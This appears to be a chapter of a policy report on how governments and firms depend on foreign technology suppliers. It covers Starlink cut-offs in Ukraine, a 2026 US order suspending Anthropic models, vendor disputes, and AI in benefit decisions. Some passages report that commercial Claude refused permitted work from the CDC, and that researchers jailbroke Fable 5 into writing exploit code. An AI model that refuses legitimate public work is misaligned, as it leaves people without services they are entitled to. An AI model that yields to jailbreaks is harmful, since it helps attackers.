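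### Starlink in Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a cyberattack disrupted the satellite network Ukraine had been using. Within days SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, switched on its satellite internet service, Starlink, in Ukraine. The country had received more than 50,000 Starlink terminals by April 2025. Its soldiers use them to communicate, aim artillery and fly drones far beyond the range of ordinary radio.

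SpaceX donated Ukraine's first Starlink terminals. In October 2022 Musk asked the Pentagon to pay for the service, which he said cost about $20 million a month, and the Pentagon signed a contract in 2023, according to Novinky's *Pentagon nakupuje služby Starlinku pro Ukrajinu*.

The first known cut-off of Starlink service in combat came in autumn 2022. Mint's *Elon Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Sept 2022*, which carries a Reuters investigation, cites three people who said Musk ordered engineers to cut coverage around Kherson while Ukraine was retaking territory there. At least a hundred terminals lost service. A Ukrainian military official said the outage stopped troops from encircling a Russian position, though Ukraine later recaptured the area. The three people believed Musk feared Russian nuclear retaliation. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying what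 was wrong with it.

Musk has acknowledged another refusal that September, when Ukraine asked for coverage near Crimea to attack Russian ships. He said SpaceX had never provided service there. Refusing new coverage is less drastic than cutting off soldiers who are using it, but in both cases one businessman would have decided where an army could fight.

In December 2024 Ukraine's army began to switch to Starshield, a military version of Starlink, under an agreement with the US government. At least on paper, this made Ukraine less exposed to Musk's decisions. But according to Digi24's *Kievul insistă pentru reînnoirea contractului pentru Starshield* (2026), it also gave the Pentagon more control over how Ukraine used the service. In return, Ukraine could carry out long-range drone strikes more effectively.

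Remote control of the terminals could also help Ukraine. In early 2026 Russian forces began fitting large numbers of Starlink terminals to their drones. Ukraine's defence ministry asked Musk for help, and within a week terminals in Ukraine lost their connection if they moved faster than 72 kilometres an hour, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Starlink* (2026).

On the night of 13 October 2026, Ukrainian drone pilots found that Starshield terminals were losing their connection above about 160 kilometres an hour. Nobody had warned the pilots. Some units lost drones worth millions of dollars, and interceptors could no longer keep up with the fastest Russian drones. The terminals worked at normal flight speeds again on 24 October.

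Officials, Musk and Trump have given conflicting accounts of who ordered limits on Ukraine's Starshield service. Two US officials and a Western official said the order came from inside the White House (Military Times, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk gave the order after discussing it with President Trump, but Reuters could not verify that report (*Musk ordered slowdown of Starlink service used by Ukraine's military*, 2026). Musk said that only the US military or the president could limit Starshield. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth pointed to SpaceX's terms of service. Trump said, "It wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon" (International Business Times UK, *Lawmakers Press Elon Musk on Who Ordered Ukraine Starshield Slowdown*, 2026).

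Musk did acknowledge restricting the commercial Starlink service, on the ground that Ukraine had broken its terms by using it for "offensive drone strikes".

The motive is also uncertain. Trump was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries, and American officials had threatened to withhold intelligence. The slowdown would be consistent with that pressure, but The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine's drone warfare vulnerability* (2026) cautions that nobody has established a connection.

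Ukraine reported new disruptions on 12 November. SpaceX said it had changed nothing, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Senators Urge SpaceX to Preserve Records on Ukraine Starshield Limits* (2026). President Zelensky said on 24 November that limits remained, especially over occupied territory.

American legislators have had little success finding out what happened. The Pentagon's inspector general declined nine senators' request to investigate and referred them to the Air Force and Space Force, according to Meduza's *Pentagon watchdog declines to investigate Starlink outages in Ukraine* (2026). In a letter of 13 November, members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026) asked SpaceX who had authorised the restrictions and under what contract. Jim Himes, who expects to chair the House Intelligence Committee from January 2027, has threatened to withhold funding from systems that the government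 does not fully control.

Ukraine is looking for substitutes for Starlink, but none will be ready soon. Eutelsat's OneWeb, the main European alternative, has about 600 satellites, compared with Starlink's 11,000, and customers have already booked all its capacity over Ukraine, according to Defence24's *Ukraine wants a European Starlink*. Ukraine's defence ministry signed a letter of intent in October with the Finnish companies ICEYE and Nokia, which plan to launch their first communications satellites in 2028. The first launches of the European Union's own network, IRIS², should follow in 2029. The Ukrainian company Himera wants to build a network of at least 100 satellites, which would take two to three years at best. It launched its first test satellite on a SpaceX rocket, according to UNN's *Ukraine plans to create its own satellite communications network* (2026).

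Ukraine's Starshield contract ends in mid-2027, before any of the new networks could replace the service. Ukrainian diplomats are therefore trying to renew the contract without knowing who slowed the service or why.

### Why some governments regained control

All four suppliers were American, and these cases, like the embargoes, are well known because something went wrong. They leave out the many electricity and telephone contracts that never caused a political crisis, so they cannot show how often reliance on a company ends badly. California and the US Treasury also regained control within three years of each other, when reformers were winning elections across the country, so the politics of the period may partly explain any pattern the two recoveries share.

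In both cases, though, the government had legal authority over the company, and that was not enough. California had the power to regulate its railroad for 32 years before it used that power effectively. A regulator also needs to know what the company is doing and be able to enforce its own decisions. Congress faced this difficulty again with SpaceX, and it bears on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses of the company's models. Anyone proposing utility-style rules for AI providers would have to solve it.

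Governments could use their authority over companies more effectively when they had alternatives to them. California's shippers had other railroads by 1910, and the Federal Reserve could do much of Morgan's work without him. A law that only capped Morgan's profits would have left the Treasury just as helpless in the next panic. Johnson also had support from businesses that disliked the railroad's charges. Banks and manufacturers that rely on AI could give similar support to governments trying to control AI providers, since they have more money and lobbyists than people who claim benefits.

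The United States had only days to decide what to do in the emergencies of 1895 and 1907, but after each panic ended, it could prepare for the next one. Ukraine, by contrast, has to build satellites while its army is still using Starshield.

Unlike California, Guatemala and Ukraine also depended on suppliers from a more powerful country. Árbenz had legal authority over United Fruit's land and a plan for competing transport, but he could not protect his government from Washington. Ukraine got its connection back in October 2026, after members of the US Congress threatened to block the administration's nominees. Ukrainians had to rely on another country's elected representatives to put pressure on the supplier.

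A government that rents AI from a foreign company is closer to Ukraine's position than to California's. It can regulate how its own offices use the AI, and a large market such as the European Union can set conditions for selling there. But the country's own voters cannot elect the officials with the most authority over the company.

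## What happens to businesses and countries when access or terms change?

A US order led Anthropic to switch off its most advanced models in June 2026. This is the best-documented case so far of a government using its authority over an AI provider to deny foreigners access to a model.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the best human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was on general sale and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

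At 5:21 that Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a government letter telling it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, because US law can treat giving a foreigner controlled technology as an export even within the country. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

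The letter cited national security but did not describe the danger. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, whose cloud hosts Anthropic's models, had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company described the flaws as minor and already known, and argued that other companies' models could find them too. It also said that nobody can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so if one narrow jailbreak justified withdrawing a model, no provider could release one. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to do so through a transparent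 legal process based on technical facts.

Later tests supported Anthropic's first objection, though Anthropic ran them itself. Three less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from Moonshot AI, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the code that exploited one of them. The government has not published its full reasoning, so outsiders can't weigh the two sides properly. Officials may also have reasonably worried that the same trick would unlock something worse, which Anthropic's tests don't address. When they sent the letter, the model had been out for three days, and they could not yet know whether it would.

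Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases. On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Some restrictions remained. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over which other partners, American and foreign, could use Mythos 5. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait longer than those who bought it directly. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

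Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, staff to help test them, and computing power for joint research. Anthropic says these promises partly continue existing cooperation, so it is unclear how many of them resulted from the suspension. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce". The company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

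The harm to users seems to have been small. Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models kept working throughout the suspension. Yasmine Abdillahi, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, points out that few institutions could have built their operations on models that were only days old. According to Dagens, the Danish broadcaster TV 2 reported that European companies and public authorities had already used the suspended models, but neither outlet named a service that failed. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what the suspension cost customers.

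The suspension is therefore good evidence that access can disappear quickly, but we can't infer much from it about how much damage losing access would do. A fairer test would be an order covering Opus 4.8 and the other models that customers had spent months connecting to their records.

Even a customer with a second model ready may not be able to switch to it immediately. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check first whether their regulators, their promises to clients and their own data rules allow the substitute. The firm also warns about software that automatically adopts the newest model. Such software could have made a company reliant on Fable 5 that week without anyone there deciding to use it.

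### How a government reaches users abroad

The US government used similar power in an earlier dispute, over email rather than AI. In November 2024, judges at the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. President Trump responded in February 2025 with sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, which barred American companies from providing him with services.

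Three months later, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his email and bank accounts. Court staff said Microsoft had cancelled his email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service, according to Africanews (2025).

Microsoft gives a different account. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company never stopped or suspended its services to the court and stayed in contact with it while "disconnecting" Khan's account, Techzine reported. The company argued that the court itself had moved Khan's email to Proton, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor*. Microsoft later asked a British parliamentary committee to correct the company's evidence about the episode. It maintains that the court decided who had access, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

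Both sides agree that Khan lost his account, and nobody claims that Microsoft cut off the whole court. They disagree about who made the decision. But even if the court itself disconnected Khan, it would have had little reason to do so without the American sanctions.

The sanctions also caused the court problems beyond email. Lawyers warned its American staff that they risked arrest if they went home, six senior officials left over concerns about the sanctions, and some outside organisations stopped working with the court, according to PBS's *Trump’s sanctions on ICC’s chief prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (2025) and Africanews. If the court had run its own server, Khan would have kept his email address, but the sanctions would still have disrupted much of the court's work.

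In both disputes, the US government affected foreign users through a company under its authority. Anthropic's public disagreement did not change the outcome for its customers.

Keeping the computers inside a country would not necessarily protect its access. Abdillahi explains that US export law generally applies to the technology and the company that owns it, wherever the machines are. A broad enough US order could therefore cover an American company's data centre in Nairobi or Frankfurt.

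Customers could not count on another American company for its newest model either, because the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

With the June order, the US government sought concessions from Anthropic, not from other countries, and it got a stricter classifier. Foreign governments lost access although they were not party to the dispute, and they could not end it by making a concession. This differs from the 1973 oil embargo and China's dispute with Japan over rare earths, but a government that can shut off a model in an afternoon could also use that power to bargain with other countries.

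One restraint on that power is that cutting off foreigners can also mean cutting off Americans, as it did in June. That restraint may weaken. The law firm Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to work out which of their users are foreign nationals. If providers and their customers build reliable checks, a later order could spare Americans, and the US government would lose less support at home.

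Abdillahi compares access to AI with access to encryption in the 1990s, when the US government classed strong encryption as a weapon under its export rules. American companies sold weakened versions abroad or left foreign markets. She attributes the end of these controls to open-source alternatives, joint pressure from Europe and businesses' wish to sell abroad. She also notes that the European Union secured better terms for its own members first. She fears a similar arrangement for AI, with full models for Americans and weaker ones for everyone else.

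Open-weight models could play the role that open-source encryption played then, but the largest models, unlike encryption programs, cannot run on a home computer.

Other governments have mostly responded with statements so far. Denmark's digitalisation minister, Christina Egelund, said the country had "rather naively bought into platforms" it does not control, according to Dagens. Yet her government expects AI to free at least 50 million hours of public-sector work by 2035, equivalent to about 30,000 full-time jobs. Unless Denmark builds or hosts much of this AI itself, it will become more exposed to such orders even as its concern about them grows.

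African governments learned of the June order from the news. Abdillahi wants them to negotiate jointly over access, because building their own AI capacity could take five to ten years. They could buy more from China, but she sees that as choosing between two foreign dependencies. The June order and the dispute over Khan's email strengthened calls in Europe for sovereign AI or other alternatives to American suppliers.

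### When a supplier is also a rival

A company can lose access to a model without any government involvement. The danger is greatest when its supplier sells a competing product. Cursor, for example, is a program for writing code with AI models from several companies. Two of those companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, also sell their own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex.

Whether a supplier gains by cutting off such a rival depends on where the rival's customers would go. Suppose the rival sells a coding tool for $20 a month. For each customer, it pays the supplier $10 for the model and spends $6 on everything else, leaving $4. The supplier spends $4 running the model, so it earns $6. If the customer bought the supplier's own tool for $20 instead, the supplier would earn $10, after spending $4 on the model and $6 on everything else.

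Cutting off the rival is therefore profitable if more than 60 percent of these customers switch to the model company's own tool. If the rival offers another good model, most of them may stay, and the model company would then lose money. The model company could instead raise its fee from $10 to $15. A rival with no other supplier would then lose $1 per customer unless it raised its own price.

The first prominent case came in June 2025, when Anthropic gave less than a week's notice before sharply reducing the Claude capacity it sold to Windsurf, another coding tool. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Users could still reach Claude in Windsurf by paying Anthropic directly. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July, Cognition bought Windsurf instead, and Anthropic restored its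 access.

A change of owner caused Cursor's trouble too. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would stop supplying Cursor with models on 12 November. Their contract allowed OpenAI to cancel after a change of control. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for, but it would supply no new models in the meantime.

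OpenAI said it was withdrawing its models from Cursor because Musk's companies had broken its terms before. Musk had admitted in court that xAI trained its own models on the output of OpenAI's models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). In *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), IDC also saw a commercial advantage for OpenAI, because the withdrawal would strengthen Codex. Both explanations can be true, since a customer that trains a competing model on a supplier's output breaks the contract and also becomes a stronger rival.

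Cursor had a good fallback. OpenAI's models handled only about 5 percent of its user traffic, according to its co-founder Michael Truell. Business Today's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* (2026) reports that within hours of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it would provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Developers who wanted to stay with OpenAI could install its Codex inside Cursor, or pay OpenAI directly and connect their own account. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), connecting their own account would not have worked for code autocompletion or background agents.

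In the end they needed none of this, because on 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that customers kept OpenAI's existing models and gained its most advanced one, GPT-6 Astra. The agreement adds protections on how SpaceX can use the models' output, but neither company has disclosed the price or explained how the protections work. The main loss for developers was probably a delay in getting OpenAI's newest models.

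OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind. The technology site TechCrunch speculated that OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centre space to OpenAI. According to Clubic, Anthropic reportedly already pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. If so, Anthropic needed SpaceX as a supplier, which may be why it treated Cursor much more generously than it had treated Windsurf a year earlier.

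Most firms that build on AI models are in a weaker position than Cursor, which had several suppliers and an owner that OpenAI and Anthropic both had reasons to deal with. A ten-person company that had tuned its product to one model would have neither advantage, and its supplier might not even notice losing its business. But Windsurf and Cursor both got their access back, so neither case shows a supplier permanently destroying a customer.

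### Losses that build up slowly

A provider can also change the terms without a dispute. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o3 and several related models for software customers on 11 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). After that date, a program that calls one of them gets an error. Versions that customers have trained further on their own data stop working on the same day.

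The effect on a customer's bill depends on which replacement is good enough. Suppose an office sends GPT-5 mini 1 billion tokens of text a month and receives 100 million in reply. At the list prices TecAdmin gives, it would pay the following:

| Model | Price per million tokens in | Price per million tokens out | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (retiring) | $0.25 | $2.00 | $450 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (OpenAI's recommended replacement) | $1.00 | $5.00 | $1,500 |
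| GPT-6 Luna (cheaper alternative) | $0.10 | $0.50 | $150 |

The bill more than triples if the office follows OpenAI's recommendation and falls by two thirds if it can use Luna. Even the higher bill is small compared with a caseworker's salary. The office will probably spend more on the staff time needed to test the new model on old cases and find out which mistakes it makes.

Google planned to retire two older Gemini models differently. From 1 December, it would automatically send requests for them to newer models, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). The customer's software would keep running, but the answers, speed and price could all change, which risks the silent degradation that Shelby describes.

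Whether providers take over their customers' knowledge is harder to establish. An insurer's staff might spend five years correcting a model's assessments of damaged roofs. If the provider trained its next model on those corrections, the insurer's competitors could buy the same expertise, or the provider could start assessing roofs itself. The insurer would lose an advantage it had paid for, though its policyholders might gain because more companies could assess roofs well.

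Providers hold some of the data they would need for this. Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days when they use Fable 5, a policy that it says has hurt it somewhat with customers. But Anthropic says it keeps the data to detect jailbreaks, and keeping data is different from training on it. Customers can also bargain for better terms. Developers liked Cursor partly because of arrangements under which nobody retained their data, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026).

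Large-scale transfer of knowledge to providers is therefore still a conjecture. In the clearest admitted case in these disputes, the knowledge came from the provider, when xAI trained its models on OpenAI's output.

Finally, dependence on foreign AI providers could shrink a country's tax base, the income and profits that its government can tax. Suppose an insurer replaces €10 million of wages with a €4 million AI service from a foreign company that pays its taxes elsewhere. If the government took 40 percent of those wages in tax, it loses €4 million. The insurer's profit rises by €6 million, and a 25 percent tax on that brings in €1.5 million, so the government collects €2.5 million less overall.

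If the provider is domestic, €1 million of the €4 million it receives goes to its employees' wages and €2 million is profit. The government collects another €900,000, which reduces the shortfall to €1.6 million. If the provider is foreign but the insurer's former staff all find equally well-paid jobs, the government recovers all of the €4 million it had lost and ends up €1.5 million ahead. In this example, whether the workers find equally well-paid jobs affects public finances more than where the provider is based.

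Nobody seems to have measured how much profit or tax revenue AI purchases have moved out of any country. The leading model companies still lose money, so most of what foreign customers pay them goes to running costs and investment. American investors may even be subsidizing some customers. The worry about profits applies to chip and cloud companies, which already charge more than their costs, and to model companies if they start doing so.

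There is better evidence for the gains to users than for these losses. The experiments that Marciniak cites found that generative AI raised workers' performance, and the price of a given level of capability has fallen quickly. Users can still benefit when they get poor terms. Suppose Denmark frees its 50 million hours each year, worth €40 each, or €2 billion in total. If providers compete for its business, it might pay them €200 million. If it has lost its fallback and a single provider can claim half the gain, it would pay €1 billion and still be €1 billion a year better off than without AI.

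If Denmark no longer had the 30,000 workers, a stoppage that interrupted welfare payments or hospital administration could cost far more than the value of the hours saved that month. The €1 billion would still cover the financial loss from one such month every few years, but the people who missed their payments would not necessarily be the ones who had benefited from the savings.

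## Who makes public decisions when government runs on bought AI?

A supplier can affect public decisions without threatening anyone, because the configuration of the AI it sells to a government can determine what a law means in practice. Goodwin and Salem argue that as AI makes more decisions, contract terms and settings function as policy.

### From a law to a model setting

Before an American agency makes a binding rule, it usually has to publish a draft, let anyone comment and answer the main objections, a process called notice and comment. Career civil servants do most of the work, which gives them a chance to spot an unlawful or foolish rule. Procurement has few of these safeguards, and political appointees can dominate it more easily. Goodwin and Salem add that agencies tend to buy AI as general "intelligence" rather than for one defined job, so a loosely written contract lets them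 extend its use later without telling the public.

Suppose that, by law, people who report a change in income late lose a month's benefit unless they had a good reason. After public comment, the agency adopts a rule that illness and bereavement count as good reasons. It then buys a model that scores each explanation from 0 to 100 and drafts a refusal if the score is below a cut-off. The contract lets the agency's managers and the vendor's engineers set the cut-off.

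Each month 10,000 people report late. With a cut-off of 50, the model drafts 2,000 refusals. A manager worried about the budget raises the cut-off to 70, and the model then drafts 3,500. If officials approve the drafts, another 1,500 people a month lose their payment, although nobody has changed the law or the rule.

| Step | Who decides | How a citizen can object |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legislators | Vote, or lobby a representative |
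| Agency rule | Officials, after publishing a draft | Comment on the draft, or sue over the final rule |
| Contract | Agency buyers and the vendor | Usually no way, though a losing bidder can challenge the award |
| Cut-off | A manager and the vendor's engineers | No way, unless somebody reveals it |
| Refusal | The official who approves the draft | Appeal |

An appeal can restore one person's payment but does not change the cut-off. If 150 of the 1,500 appeal and all win, the other 1,350 still lose their money every month.

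Citizens can sometimes challenge how an agency uses an algorithm. In 2018 an Arkansas judge struck down the state's use of an algorithm that set disabled people's hours of home care, because the state had not given the public proper notice. But federal protection is limited, because the main federal statute on rulemaking exempts rules about benefits from its public comment requirement. Whether the public can comment on those rules depends on other laws and the agency's own policy.

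Agencies gave clerks unpublished instructions long before AI, and a memo telling two hundred clerks to be stricter could have the same effect as raising the cut-off in an AI system. But the clerks might apply the memo unevenly or leak it, whereas a new cut-off applies to every claim at once. On the other hand, an auditor with access to the system can read the cut-off, which is easier than measuring how strict two hundred people are.

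### Do officials overrule the model?

The higher cut-off matters less if officials read the drafts critically. Research is mixed on whether people trust AI recommendations over human judgement, though Goodwin and Salem write that it consistently finds they do.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite evidence against it. Some of the clearest evidence for this bias comes from medicine. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), in *Automation bias*, reviewed 74 studies and pooled the few with comparable data. Wrong advice from a computer raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent. Doctors who would get 20 of 100 cases wrong on their own would therefore get about 25 wrong with bad advice.

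In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a person or an AI system. People who knew a little about AI were most likely to rely on it too much. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, and those who knew more were less prone to either error.

Dutch civil servants in a 2023 study deferred no more to an algorithm than to a human expert. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments with 605, 904 and 1,345 people, the last group all civil servants. Participants received a prediction that conflicted with other evidence, and they followed it about equally often whether they believed it came from an algorithm or a human expert. They may still have relied too much on the algorithm, since people can also defer too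 much to experts. The civil servants also took part shortly after a scandal over an algorithm that had helped Dutch authorities wrongly accuse parents of benefit fraud, which may have made them unusually wary.

Evidence from real decisions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is also encouraging. Staff there see a computer-generated risk score when they decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. For a time, a software fault produced some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

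The Allegheny staff had other information about each family and time to consider it. The official with 400 drafts to approve in a four-hour morning has only 36 seconds for each. How much that official defers to the model probably depends more on the workload, which the agency controls, than on any general human trust in machines.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best-documented fight over AI contract terms is between Anthropic and the Pentagon. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. Anthropic had no technical means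 of enforcing these limits and could not see what the military asked the model.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon AI contract.

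On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, but allowed six months for agencies that needed time, like the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

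In the formal designation, dated 3 March, the government used powers it normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, sent Amodei new contract language with the message "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

#### Removing Claude

Several civilian agencies blocked Claude within days. The health department announced that it would disable Claude before it told staff, on 2 March, to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Claude was hard to trace because it also ran inside other companies' products, including Microsoft's Copilot, Amazon's Bedrock and software from the defence contractor Palantir.

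Palantir runs Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for intelligence data. Claude and other models in Maven helped analysts identify possible military targets from satellite images and drone footage, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI* (2026), a Polish summary of a BBC investigation. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Hegseth set the six-month deadline, so the military had to replace Claude during a war.

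The Pentagon missed the deadline by more than a month. On 10 September Michael said that about 90 percent of the work on classified systems had moved to other models (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The BBC's sources said that the military was still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). Their account is hard to reconcile with Michael's statement that Maven had switched months earlier.

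Meanwhile the government softened its broadest measures. Its lawyers told the California court that contractors could keep using Claude for non-military work, and that the designation did not stop them from using it to write software for military systems, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. By April White House officials were discussing Anthropic's new Mythos model with Amodei. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use the model, according to news reports that the court cites. In December Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available to vetted public-sector security teams through Amazon's government cloud, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

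#### In court

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair hearing. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own vendors.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block tasks the Pentagon considered authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He interpreted the law as applying to a company's actions, regardless of its motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed, saying the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement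 of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Together the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, while other agencies may use it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed similar pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

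### Should a vendor be able to refuse?

Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. If the law permits a military operation and elected leaders order it, a vendor that forbids it overrides the people the public chose. This argument holds even for someone who dislikes autonomous weapons, because a company with the power to forbid those could also forbid helping an ally. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. He objects to a vendor that supplies a critical system and keeps control over its lawful uses.

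Vendors' limits can also interfere with ordinary public work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, which then had to ask Anthropic to let it do its work. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and nobody has shown that the CDC was unhappy with the result.

The first argument for Anthropic is that "lawful" is a weak limit. Suppose an agency may legally buy location records from data brokers. Without AI, it might never have had enough staff to compile them into a log of every citizen's movements. If legislators never considered that use, the lack of a ban is little evidence of what voters want. Anthropic also refused openly and offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor, so the Pentagon could still buy the capability if another company would sell it.

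Goodwin and Salem find it worrying that only a company's resolve, and no law, stood in the way. Such a check lasts only until the company changes its mind or a rival accepts the contract. In this case, the rival, OpenAI, says it kept similar limits and that its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell has also said that the Pentagon wants neither mass surveillance of Americans nor weapons without human involvement, according to WFMD. If these statements are accurate, the two sides were fighting mainly over who could set the limits.

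Neither side's position gave the public much of a role. Michael and Amodei exchanged contract drafts by email for three months, and Hegseth imposed his clause by memorandum. Americans learned about the terms because the negotiations went badly and both sides took their case to the press. If Anthropic had quietly accepted the terms, the same change in policy might have gone unnoticed. The democratic argument for the Pentagon is therefore much stronger for uses Congress has debated than for those where officials rely on its silence.

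### Who depended on whom?

Michael said that, regardless of the dispute, it was a mistake for the Pentagon to let itself become "solely reliant on one model". Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the slow removal showed such systems are "not just plug and play".

But Anthropic could not have used this dependence to stop an operation. Judge Lin found that the company could not alter or shut down a model once it was delivered to the military's systems. Unlike the customers whose access Anthropic switched off in June 2026, the Pentagon could keep running the old model while it found a new one. Anthropic's leverage came from the Pentagon's wish for better terms and newer models.

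The Pentagon had good alternatives too. It signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI, and Michael says Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster. He has an obvious reason to say so, and nobody has published figures on how much the change cost or how many mistakes it caused.

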